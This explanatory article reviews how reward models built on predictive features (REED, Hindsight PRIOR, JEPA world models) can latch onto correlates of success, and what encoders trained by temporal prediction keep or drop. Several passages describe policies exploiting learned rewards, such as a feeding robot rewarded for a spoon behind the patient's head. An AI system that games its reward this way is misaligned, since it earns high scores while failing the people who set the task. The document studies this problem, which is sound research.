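# Causal confusion and exploitable shortcuts in reward models built on predictive features

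## What are predictive features in a reward model, and what is the worry?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an artificial agent's behaviour and stands in for the reward its designers want maximised. Engineers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Many reward models take as input the internal features of a network that learned to predict what comes next, such as the next camera frame, the order of events in a video or the next word, rather than raw images or text. These predictive features can make reward learning more efficient, but they may also lead the reward model to favour things that merely accompany success. A policy trained on its scores could then learn to produce those things without succeeding at the task.

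### Reward models and pairwise preferences

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state (the angles of a robot's joints, the position of a cup), the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that picks actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each action given the state. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward is multiplied by a discount factor just below 1 for each step of delay.

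In a simulator, programmers can write the reward themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers harder tasks, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg, where nobody knows how to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensors. The true reward, meaning the quantity the designers care about, exists only in people's judgement, and asking a person to score every step of training would be far too expensive. The researchers instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward from the answers, and the policy trained on that reward. As the policy improved, people compared new clips of its behaviour. They judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

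The step from comparisons to a reward uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of clip A, and $R_B$ the same sum for clip B. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose the network assigns rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to the three steps of clip A, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to those of clip B. The sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and training adjusts the network so that B's sum rises relative to A's. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward scale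 to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 5 to both leaves it at 0.73, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out for the general case, so a single score has no absolute meaning. The labels also don't show which features of a clip earned it the preference. If the robot lifts the cup in every preferred clip and its arm is also near the right edge of the picture, a reward for lifted cups and a reward for arms near the right edge can fit the comparisons equally well. The two rewards diverge outside the labelled clips, where the reward model's behaviour is "learned rather than observed", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, puts it. When two rewards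 fit the labels equally well, the network tends to learn the one it can compute most easily from its input, so it matters where the input features came from.

### Four designs that use predictive features

A feature here is a quantity that a network computes in its inner layers. Predictive features are those that a network learned at least partly through training to predict later observations, later features, the order of events or the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar term in its title more narrowly, for stored answers to particular questions about the future, such as how often an agent will visit each state. It distinguishes these from a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any such question. Predictive features, as defined here, include those in the inner layers of both.

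In one design, the reward model and a dynamics predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns raw input into features. The dynamics predictor estimates the next state from the current state and action. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind called REED. It trains the encoder on both next-state prediction and human preferences, and a single linear layer turns the encoder's features into a reward.

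Other designers put the reward model on top of a world model, a learned simulator that compresses each observation into a latent state and predicts the next state. The best-known example is Dreamer, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). Its reward predictor takes as input the same latent state that the network learns to forecast, and its policy learns entirely from imagined sequences of these states and their predicted rewards. Dreamer's reward predictor learns from rewards provided by the environment. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces those rewards with human judgement. Its system, DROPJ, builds a world model of a car-racing game from recorded drives without rewards, lets a person drive inside the simulation,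 and then collects human judgements of which of two simulated clips is better and why. The reward model trained on these judgements takes in the latent state, a memory of earlier states and the action. To drive the car, a planner simulates many random action sequences, carries out the first few actions of the one with the highest predicted return, and plans again.

A simpler variant uses examples of success instead of preferences. *DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier on the latent state to estimate the probability that a robot has completed its task, and that probability is the reward. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses the same classifier to adapt robot policies inside a world model.

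Progress rewards estimate how far a task has advanced. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the usual automatic method treats later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. This needs no human labels, but it assumes that progress increases with time. That assumption can cause problems in ordinary use. For *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026), people recorded 150 demonstrations of a robot straightening a doll, which lasted from 5.9 to 53 seconds. If a label is the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed, the same pose of the doll gets different labels in different recordings, so the robot's trainers used the time left until completion instead. Current progress rewards are often built on large pretrained models. For example, *Event2Reward* (2026) adds a progress output to a vision-language model, a network that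 takes in both images and text, and trains it partly on temporal labels.

The standard reward model for chatbots is a language model with a small linear layer on its final hidden state, in place of the layer that predicts the next token. In a typical example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) builds its reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trains it with the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model made this way inherits the language model's representations, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the reward model's preferences to those representations.

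These designs differ in how far the reward labels can reshape the features. DiWA freezes the world model before training the classifier, so the classifier can only reweight what the latent state already contains. REED keeps training its encoder on both preferences and prediction. A language reward model starts with predictive features, which preference training usually changes. Progress rewards are at the other extreme, since the fully automatic version takes its labels from the order of the frames. Evidence about one design may therefore not fully apply to another.

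### Causes, correlates and shortcuts

Suppose a hotel manager wants clean rooms but only has time to put her head round each door. For years the clean rooms have smelled of lemon, because the cleaning spray does. Scrubbing causes cleanliness, while the lemon scent is only a correlate. The scent has varied with cleanliness in every room she has seen, but adding it to a dirty room doesn't remove the dirt. An intervention, which changes one thing on purpose and measures the outcome, can distinguish a cause from a correlate. Observation only records what tends to occur together.

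If the manager's scores depend on the scent, they show causal confusion, which means that a learned judgement relies on features that correlate with the outcome instead of the features the outcome depends on. The scent is a shortcut that predicts cleanliness well until conditions change. If the hotel switches to an unscented spray, for example, she will mark down spotless rooms. The switch causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a judgement was learned from and the data it is later applied to. Now suppose she pays the cleaners by score, and some of them find that a few puffs of lemon earn the same bonus as half an hour of scrubbing. Spraying instead of scrubbing is exploitation, because it raises the score without serving the true goal. The change of spray separated scent from cleanliness by accident, but here the bonus gives the cleaners a reason to separate them.

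*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if a large share of preferred answers are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry reward model may give those traits more weight even on questions where they don't affect quality.

### Three claims inside the worry

The worry about predictive features is a chain of three claims:

1. Predictive training favours certain features, namely those that help to forecast what comes next, whether or not the desired outcome depends on them.
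2. A reward model built on those features relies on correlates of the outcome instead of its causes.
3. A policy trained on that reward model exploits the difference, so that learned reward rises while true reward stalls or falls.

Encoding the lemon scent would help a model forecast events in the hotel, since the scent comes just before the cleaning trolley moves to the next door. But an encoded feature need not influence the score. If the manager had often seen scented rooms that were dirty and unscented rooms that were clean, she would have given the scent little weight when judging rooms, however useful it was for forecasting. Similarly, a reward model would give an irrelevant feature little weight if its training comparisons broke the correlation between that feature and quality. So showing that predictive training keeps irrelevant features does not by itself show that they affect the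 reward.

A reward model that relies on a correlate will not necessarily be exploited. The policy may be unable to produce the correlate without the intended outcome, or training may stop before it learns to. Designers also take precautions. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons while the policy trains prevents it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *Dream to Remember* ends an imagined attempt once the success classifier passes 90% confidence, which keeps the policy from collecting reward after the task is done. Chandra and colleagues keep the policy close to one that imitates human demonstrations, though for a different reason. A policy trained inside a world model can exploit errors in the simulated physics as well as errors in the reward, and a bad real-world result is not enough to tell which was at fault.

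Reward models can also learn exploitable shortcuts without any predictive training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that learned from preferences alone. In one of their simulations, a robot feeds a patient. The spoon approaches the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples, so its distance from the mouth and the signed difference between their positions rise and fall together. The reward model relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so it gave high scores to a spoon behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward does well on held-out test data but a policy that optimises it does badly under the true reward.

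Their result makes it harder to blame predictive features when a policy exploits a reward model that uses them, because the same policy might have exploited a reward model without them. Direct evidence requires two reward models trained on the same comparisons, one with predictive features and one without, in a setting where the experimenters have planted a correlate and know the true reward. They would then train a policy on each reward model and compare the true reward that the two policies earn. Studies that inspect only the features, only the reward model's accuracy, or only one kind of reward model provide indirect evidence, because each tests only one step of the argument.

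There is also a respectable case for expecting the opposite result, that predictive training moves a reward model closer to causes. Metcalf and colleagues argue that people probably judge behaviour by its outcomes rather than by isolated pairs of state and action. The usual reward model scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so nothing in its training makes it represent what an action leads to. They hypothesise that a dynamics task corrects this, because an encoder that has learned to predict consequences will treat different actions with similar outcomes alike, which lets the reward model generalise further from a few human labels. They also expect steadier reward estimates, since the encoder learns from everything the policy has experienced and not just from the labelled clips. For example, an encoder that represents where the spoon will end up has information that helps distinguish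 a mouthful from a near miss. However, it will also represent whatever else reliably follows from the motion, and the reward model still has to learn from the preference labels which of those consequences the patient cares about.

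## How are predictive features built into a reward model, and what do they gain?

Metcalf and colleagues tested their argument about outcomes by comparing an existing preference-learning method, PEBBLE, with and without REED's next-state prediction. PEBBLE trains a reward model and a policy side by side, much as Christiano and colleagues did, but it needs fewer labels because the policy explores before the first comparisons arrive and the system recomputes the reward of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

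### How REED works

Take a simulated walking robot, whose state lists the positions and speeds of its body parts and whose actions set the forces at its joints. REED's state encoder $f_s$ turns the state $s_t$ into a code, a short list of numbers, and an action encoder $f_a$ does the same for the action $a_t$. Another network, $f_{sa}$, combines both codes into a fused code, from which a predictor $g_d$ estimates the code of the next state:

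$$z^s_t = f_s(s_t), \qquad z^a_t = f_a(a_t), \qquad z^{sa}_t = f_{sa}(z^s_t, z^a_t), \qquad \hat z^s_{t+1} = g_d(z^{sa}_t)$$

The predictor is a single linear layer, so it can compute little by itself. Training therefore puts information about the action's consequences into the fused code, where the reward model can use it.

PEBBLE's network takes the state and action concatenated as a single input. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) explain in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that REED needs separate state and action encoders because its prediction target is an encoding of the next state alone. A joint encoder would also encode the next action, which depends on the policy, so the reward would depend on the policy too.

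REED computes the target by running the same state encoder on the actual next state. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) calls such methods self-predictive and contrasts them with observation-predictive methods, which forecast the observation itself. In a self-predictive method, the target depends on the encoder, so the encoder can make prediction easier by leaving details out of its representation of the state.

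Small extra layers shorten the predicted and actual codes to vectors $\hat y$ and $y$, and a loss compares them. REED comes in two versions with different losses. The distillation version uses

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\cos(\hat y, \text{sg}(y))$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a perfect prediction gives a loss of −1. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats $y$ as fixed and moves only the prediction. The contrastive version turns prediction into a multiple-choice question, in which the predicted code must be closer to the true next state than to other states $y_k$ from the same batch. Leaving out some bookkeeping about which pairs enter the sum, its loss is

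$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\hat y,\, y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y,\, y_k)/\tau}}$$

Metcalf and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.005, which magnifies small differences in cosine similarity. Suppose there are only two candidates, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 for the true next state and 0.89 for the other. Dividing the gap of 0.01 by $\tau$ gives 2, so the true state gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

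An encoder can minimize the distillation loss by giving every state the same code, a failure called collapse. Every prediction is then perfect, but the code contains no information. Under the contrastive loss, a constant code leaves all candidates tied, so the loss stays high.

The reward model shares $f_s$, $f_a$ and $f_{sa}$ with the prediction task. The predictor and the shortening layers serve prediction only. On top of the fused code, the reward model has one linear layer and a squashing function that keeps each reward between −1 and 1. Every few thousand steps of policy training (20,000 for the walking robot), the system goes through a round of updates:

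1. It trains the encoders on prediction, using transitions from everything the policy has experienced, and copies them into the reward model.
2. It picks pairs of short clips on which three separately trained reward models disagree most, and a labeller compares them.
3. It trains the reward models on all comparisons so far with the Bradley-Terry loss, which also adjusts the shared encoders.
4. It recomputes the stored rewards and goes back to training the policy.

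Features trained by prediction learn from much more data than the preference comparisons include. Fifty comparisons of two 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, while the walking robot's policy trains for 500,000 steps.

### What the simulated tests found

The labellers in these experiments were programs that compared clips by their true reward. Metcalf and colleagues used locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, and ran each condition with 10 random seeds. Their score compares a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. It is the true reward the first policy earns divided by what the second earns at the same stage, averaged over training. The score therefore reflects both how fast the first policy learns and how well it performs at the end. It can exceed 1 if the first policy learns faster than the second.

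With 50 labels on walker-walk, where a two-legged figure must walk, PEBBLE scored 0.21, distillation REED 0.66 and contrastive REED 0.62. On cheetah-run, the scores were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.70, in the same order. On quadruped-walk, PEBBLE scored 0.38 and distillation REED 0.65. The paper's main results table lists 0.31 for contrastive REED, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's abstract and appendix give 0.83, as did Metcalf and colleagues in 2022.

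The abstract also states that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500. Against PEBBLE, this holds on quadruped-walk, where PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500 labels. It holds less well on walker-walk (0.74) and cheetah-run (0.86), although the spread between seeds is wide. The gains also depend on the underlying preference-learning method. Adding REED to PrefPPO, an older method, raised the walker-walk score with 50 labels only from 0.51 to 0.58 and slightly lowered the cheetah-run score.

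REED kept its lead when labels were unreliable. On walker-walk with 50 labels, 10% of them wrong, both versions of REED scored 0.44, compared with 0.22 for PEBBLE. On quadruped-walk with 500 labels from a labeller that erred more often on close calls, they scored 0.68 and 0.85, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE. But with 500 labels on quadruped-walk, REED's lead was larger when the labels were perfect than with either kind of error, so the tables only partly support Metcalf and colleagues' claim that the benefit is especially large when labels are wrong.

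Any extra training task, predictive or not, might improve an encoder. To test this, the team replaced next-state prediction with a task that matches each camera image to an altered copy of itself, such as a cropped one. This task also uses all of the policy's experience, but it includes no actions or consequences. On walker-walk from images with 50 labels, it left PEBBLE's score at 0.06, while the two REED versions reached 0.18 and 0.28. With 1,000 labels, the image task raised the score from 0.11 to 0.46, while the REED versions reached 0.68 and 0.61. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an extra task, and a larger part from dynamics. The cheetah-run results are less clear, since no method scored above 0.23 from images.

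A further check gave PEBBLE REED's separate encoders without the prediction task. The table compares scores with perfect labels.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Separate encoders only | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Button-press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | collapsed | 0.49 |
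| Sweep-into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | collapsed | 0.21 |

Prediction makes a large difference on the locomotion tasks, where the new architecture matters little. On the two MetaWorld robot-arm tasks, the architecture matters more, and separate encoders without prediction do best. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the architecture does not explain REED's gains, which seems right for locomotion. On the robot-arm tasks, it is unclear from their results whether prediction helped at all when the reward model learned from state variables. When it learned from images, REED did beat PEBBLE on button-press, but the team did not report image-based results for separate encoders alone.

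The collapse on MetaWorld happened because little changes from one moment to the next on a tabletop. The stored states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, so a nearly constant code already predicts well. With images, where the average was 0.7, the distillation version did not collapse. On the sweep-into task, the team also got better results by running the prediction task only at every fifth update of the reward model, because more frequent training overfitted to prediction and made the reward model less accurate about preferences. The two tasks share an encoder, and the features that help one evidently need not help the other.

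### Stability and reuse of the reward

Two further experiments address the reasons Metcalf and colleagues gave for expecting dynamics to help. They had predicted steadier reward estimates, so they measured how much the reward for the same transition varied as the reward model was updated. REED's rewards varied less than PEBBLE's when there were few labels, but there was little difference from about 500 labels onwards. This is consistent with the pattern of the scores.

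They had also predicted better generalisation, which they tested by freezing a finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. This is a harder test than the main experiments because the new policy can reach states the old one never visited, and no fresh labels will correct the reward there. Policies trained on frozen REED rewards earned more true reward than those trained on frozen PEBBLE rewards. On quadruped-walk with more than 200 labels, the new policy learned faster from the REED reward than from the true reward. On walker-walk, it usually did slightly worse than the policy that had trained alongside the reward model, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the original experience.

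This is the closest the REED experiments come to testing exploitation, and the result is mildly reassuring. But Metcalf and colleagues trained the new policy in the same simulated environment as the old one. They added no misleading correlate in any experiment and did not change the environment after the reward model had learned. If the REED reward relied on something that always accompanies good walking in the simulator, these tests would not reveal it. The REED and PEBBLE reward models also learned from different comparisons, because each run drew clips from its own policy's experience and chose the pairs on which its own reward models disagreed. The scores are therefore good evidence that prediction reduces the number of labels needed in locomotion tasks, but only indirect evidence about causal confusion.

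### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Apart from the final squashing, a REED reward is a weighted sum of the entries in the fused code. Researchers have made more systematic use of this linear form with successor features, which predict how much of each feature an agent will encounter. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of features of a state and $w$ a list of weights, with the reward equal to $\phi(s)^\top w$. Carvalho and colleagues define the successor features of a policy $\pi$ as the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent follows that policy, and the expected return is then the same weighted sum applied to the totals:

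$$\psi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \psi^\pi(s)^\top w$$

Suppose one feature records whether a cup is in the air and another whether the table is wet, and a policy's expected discounted totals for these features are 8 and 2. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the expected return is 7. If the designers decide that a wet table is worse than they thought and change its weight to −2, they can calculate the new expected return, 4, without running the policy again.

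Successor features are convenient when a system must consider many possible rewards. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) describes a method that freezes all but the last layer of a preference-trained network and samples thousands of weight vectors that could explain the preferences. Once the method has computed a policy's successor features, it can evaluate the policy under each sample with one multiplication. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses successor features to estimate the best achievable return under each candidate reward. Its method needs this estimate because it assumes that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

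In both cases, prediction speeds up the evaluation of policies, but the features $\phi$ may come from elsewhere. *TD-JEPA* (2025) also trains the features by latent prediction. When someone later supplies a reward function, it finds the weighted sum of features closest to that function.

Even the closest weighted sum of the features may be far from the reward. The features must span the reward, meaning that some choice of weights reproduces it, and Carvalho and colleagues point out that general methods for learning features do not guarantee this. Designers often add a loss that penalises the squared gap between the reward and the weighted sum, but this requires reward data while the features are being learned. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues similarly that successful prediction in a latent space does not prove that the space preserves the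 distinctions that matter for reward.

A missing feature can produce causal confusion. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the cup is in the air and 0 otherwise. Among 100 recorded states, the cup is in the air in 50, the arm is near the right edge of the picture in 50, and both are true in 45. If the features include the arm's position but nothing about the cup, the least-squares weight on the arm is 45/50, or 0.9. The reward model then predicts a reward of 0.9 when the arm is near the edge, whether or not the cup is in the air. More labels of the same kind would not help, because no feature describes the cup.

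*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tries to limit the harm from this reward projection error. Its method keeps the features and policies fixed and chooses the weights by considering how well the resulting policy will perform, rather than only minimising squared error. This may give better weights, but it cannot add a feature that prediction left out.

Successor features have a separate problem with distribution shift. The totals in $\psi^\pi$ hold only while the environment responds to actions in the same way, so on a slippery floor they would be wrong even if the reward weights were right. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose features that are just rich enough to predict the reward after any sequence of actions. In their simplest example, a nine-square grid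 gives a reward in the right-hand column, so the features need to record only the column. Such features can carry over to tasks with different dynamics and rewards if the states that were interchangeable before remain so. This is closer to what a reward model needs than plain next-state prediction, which gives columns no priority over rows. However, learning these features requires observed rewards, which designers lack when they turn to a reward model.

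### Using a world model to assign credit

A predictive model can also influence a reward model without supplying its input features. A preference applies to a whole clip, and many ways of dividing the reward among its steps fit the preference equally well. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, use a world model to choose among them. They argue that people judging behaviour attend only to some moments, probably those that best predict what happens next.

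Their world model is a transformer, a type of network that computes attention weights to determine how much each earlier step contributes to a prediction. After a clip has ended, the method, Hindsight PRIOR, reads off the weight $\alpha_t$ on each step, averaged over the network's layers. It multiplies the clip's total predicted reward $\hat G$ by these weights to get a target for each step, and adds the squared distance from the targets to the usual preference loss:

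$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}(\hat r_t,\ \alpha_t \hat G)$$

For example, if a four-step clip has a total of 10 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the targets are 1, 1, 7 and 1.

Verma and Metcalf again used simulated labellers, with five seeds per task. Their method averaged 0.66 to PEBBLE's 0.56 on six MetaWorld tasks, and 0.59 to PEBBLE's 0.48 on three DeepMind Control tasks. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Most of the advantage disappeared when they spread credit evenly over the steps instead of using the attention weights, so the weights seem to matter.

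In another control relevant to REED, Verma and Metcalf dropped the credit targets and trained the reward network's own features on dynamics, with a loss that places two states close together if they have similar rewards and similar futures. This beat PEBBLE only marginally. The task, loss and architecture all differ from REED's, but the result suggests that the large gains on walker-walk may not extend to every way of building dynamics into a reward model.

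They also tried a $\lambda$ so large that the attention targets outweighed the preferences, and the system learned nothing useful. The attention weights identify important moments, but the preference labels have to show whether those moments are good or bad. The method assumes, as its authors acknowledge, that the states that matter for the world model's predictions also matter to the person judging. In the feeding task from the previous section, the moment the spoon leaves the bowl might best predict the rest of the movement, while the patient cares about the moment it reaches the mouth. The method would then shift credit towards a correlate of a good mouthful. Like the REED experiments, these tests included no planted correlate or change of environment that could reveal such a mistake.

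### Later designs

Since the work on REED and Hindsight PRIOR (2022 to 2024), systems for robots have often attached a reward head, a small network that outputs a reward, directly to a large world model. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a reward head jointly with a model that generates video of what a robot's actions will lead to. The joint training is meant to make the rewards match the outcome in the generated video, and to make the video model better at distinguishing success from failure. But because the rewards are matched to the generated outcome, if the model generates a successful grasp where a real gripper would slip, the reward head will probably reward the grasp.

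In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), the reward head learns to copy the scores of an existing reward model, so the system doesn't have to turn each latent state back into an image and send it to a separate judge. Because the head has no independent source of truth, it will tend to reproduce the original model's shortcuts, and it may add its own if the latent state lacks information that was in the image. *DexWAC* (2026) restricts the reward head's input to the elapsed time and the state at the end of a short sequence of actions, which lets a robot-hand policy train entirely on imagined experience.

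*UBP2* (2026) stays closer to REED's setting and learns both dynamics and a reward from preferences. While labels are still available, its planner favours behaviour with a high predicted return and behaviour about which its reward, dynamics and value models are uncertain. This could help a labeller notice some mistaken rewards early. It would not help with a shortcut that all the reward models share, because their wrong predictions would agree. The search for uncertain cases also ends when the label budget runs out.

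The standard tests have changed less than reward model designs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces a method that learns from ratings and compares it with PEBBLE and three other methods on six DeepMind Control tasks, using simulated feedback. The simulated labeller uses the environment's own reward function, as it did for REED, so such a test mainly measures how much feedback a method needs to recover a known reward in an unchanged environment.

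## Which features does temporal prediction keep, and which does it drop?

A reward model built on predictive features can use only the information that its encoder keeps, and self-predictive training, as in REED, allows the encoder to leave out whatever is hard to predict. Most research on what such encoders leave out concerns a close relative of REED, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which usually learns from video without any reward. An encoder $f$ turns each observation $x_t$ into a code, and a predictor $g$ estimates the next code, often with the help of the action $a_t$. Training minimises

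$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x_t), a_t) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(f(x_t))$$

The regulariser $R$ prevents collapse by requiring the codes to vary across the training data. It doesn't specify what they should vary with.

### Why a fixed background can win

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, showed how an encoder can satisfy this loss without representing anything that moves. Suppose each training video has its own background of random noise, which stays the same throughout the video. The encoder can use some of the background's pixel values as the code. The code is then the same for every frame, so a predictor that returns its input makes no error. One regulariser they tested penalises entries of the code that vary too little between videos and entries that are correlated with each other. The noise differs between videos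 and its pixels are independent, so both penalties, and therefore the total loss, are zero even though the code contains nothing about the objects in the scene.

A contrastive loss has the same weakness, because when the alternatives come from other videos, a code that identifies the background is enough to pick out the true next state. REED's contrastive version could be solved the same way if backgrounds differed between episodes.

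To see whether training finds this solution, the team generated a million short videos of a dot moving around a square, and gave the predictor the dot's displacement as the action. The background was either noise or a photograph, and depending on the dataset it changed at every frame or stayed fixed for the whole video. The researchers then froze each model and trained a probe, a single linear layer, to read the dot's position from the code. The probe found the dot when the backgrounds changed but failed when they were fixed, even though the researchers had tuned the settings separately for each condition. Models trained to reconstruct the image had to represent the dot to draw it, so the probe worked on them even with fixed backgrounds, unless these were very bright.

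Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) generalise the zero-loss argument in *H-JEPA*. They prove that no regulariser can rule out the background solution if the regulariser depends only on the distribution of individual codes and not on their order in time. Given enough different backgrounds, an encoder can map them to codes with any distribution the regulariser requires. The argument fails if every video has the same background, because a code for the background would then be constant.

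They also show that other solutions can have the same loss as this one. If a robot arm's next position follows exactly from its current position and the action, encoding the arm also allows perfect prediction, so training could end up encoding either the arm or the background. When unpredictable contact or occlusion affects the arm's movement, encoding the background gives the lower loss.

### Choosing a set of features

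The simplest account of these results is that an encoder ranks features by how slow or predictable they are and keeps the best. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that this is only right when features evolve independently. In general, they find, training selects a whole set of features at once. Among the sets that exactly fill the code, it favours the one whose present values carry the most information about the set's own next values:

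$$S^\star \in \arg\max_{S}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

Here $Y_t(S)$ denotes the values at time $t$ of the features in the set $S$. The mutual information $I$ is how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity are removed by knowing the other. The proof assumes an ideally trained encoder, a regulariser that forces every encoder's codes into the same distribution, and prediction errors that follow a bell curve. Without the last assumption, training maximises only a lower bound on the mutual information.

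Consider a code with room for a single bit, and three candidates that are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time:

- A background bit differs between episodes but never changes within one. Its present value determines its next value, so it carries 1 bit about its future.
- A task bit, such as whether the robot is holding the cup, flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The uncertainty that remains about its next value is $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$ bits, so it carries 0.53.
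- A traffic light takes a fresh random colour at every step and carries 0.

The encoder keeps the background bit, even if the reward depends entirely on the cup.

Now add a cyclist who rides at the next step if the light is green at this one, and otherwise stops. The cyclist's present state is no help in predicting the cyclist's next state, so on their own the cyclist and the light each score 0. Together they score 1, because the light now determines what the cyclist does next. If the code must hold whole bits, the best set depends on its size in a surprising way:

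| Room in the code | Best set | Bits about its own future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Background | 1 |
| 2 bits | Background, task bit | 1.53 |
| 3 bits | Background, light, cyclist | 2 |

With three bits, any set that includes the task bit reaches at most 1.53. The larger code therefore drops the task bit, which the smaller code kept, and includes a light whose own future is unpredictable.

Levy and colleagues tested the rule on artificial image sequences, with codes of only three numbers. In one experiment, each frame showed two photographs and a random light, and exactly one photograph changed at each step. When the light better predicted which photograph would change, a probe read the light more accurately from the code, although the light's next colour remained random. In another experiment, two pairs of images competed for space in the code. Strengthening the links within one pair made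 the code represent the other pair less well, although the other pair's behaviour had not changed. Enlarging a group of mutually predictive images from 2 to 16 made its members harder to decode, until the code represented a competing pair better. These tests support the direction of each effect, but they don't show how large it would be in large models on natural video.

Under this rule, whether a feature counts as slow also depends on the interval between observations. Zhang, Terver and colleagues built a stack of JEPAs in which each level predicts twice as far ahead as the level below. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of its leg posture, which changes many times faster. The researchers found little such loss in two simulated manipulation tasks, where the features changed at more similar speeds.

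### What trained encoders have lost

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for missing features in simple games whose variables they knew exactly. Their version of Pong has a fast ball, two bats controlled by the agent and a slowly changing score. They trained a JEPA called LeWorldModel on it and measured how well a probe could recover each feature, with an error of 0 being perfect and 1 being no better than always guessing the average. The error was 0.003 for the score, 0.999 for the ball and 1.002 for the bats. With an untrained, randomly initialized encoder, the error for the ball was only 0.143, so training had removed information about the ball, which was not apparent from the training loss.

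Tuning reduced the ball's error to 0.163, but in two more complicated games, a cactus that the player must jump over and a set of moving obstacles remained almost undetectable. The code had 192 dimensions and Pong has only six state variables, so the encoder did not run out of dimensions. Predictive closure instead limits how much information the code can hold, and an encoder may be able to use up that capacity on ever finer detail about slow features. Losing the ball matters a great deal if a reward model should recognise a good return before anyone scores, but less if the reward is the final score.

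*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) describes a test in which the reward depended on a feature that a JEPA dropped. A small patch in the corner of each image took a random value at every step, while the background moved predictably. The agent earned a reward if its action matched the patch. A probe identified the patch's value from the JEPA's code with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on the code of a model trained to reconstruct the image reached 100%. Enlarging the JEPA's code from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only to 56%.

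This agrees with predictive closure, since the patch did not help predict anything else in the image. But unpredictability cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 51% in another condition where the agent's action controlled the patch, so a predictor that received the action could have forecast it. Perhaps training had settled on encoding the background, one of several solutions with a low loss.

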